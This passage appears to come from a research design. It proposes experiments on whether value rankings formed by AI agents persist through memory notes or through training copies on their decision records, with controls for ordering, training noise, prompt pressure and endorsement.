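| Fresh conversation with the copy's own notes | The ranking survives through memory |
| Fresh conversation with notes from another group | The notes carry the ranking, if it follows them |
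| Fresh copy trained on the records, without notes | The ranking has entered the weights |

In the third condition, the predicted ranking would be that of the group that wrote the notes. The researchers should shuffle the records before training the copies. Otherwise the order of the training examples could have an effect of its own. They should also train several copies on each group's records, because random differences between training runs could look like an effect of the sequence.

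The experiment should instruct only half the agents to stay consistent with their earlier decisions. If only the instructed agents reached the predicted rankings, the result would support premise 3 but not premise 2, because the pressure to resolve the conflict would have come from the prompt.

To test endorsement, the researchers would show each copy all three sequences and the rankings they led to, then ask whether it would keep its own ranking. The answer would be weak evidence, since a model may endorse a ranking and then abandon it. A better test would compare the copy's verdicts on further dilemmas with those of copies that had learned nothing about the other sequences.
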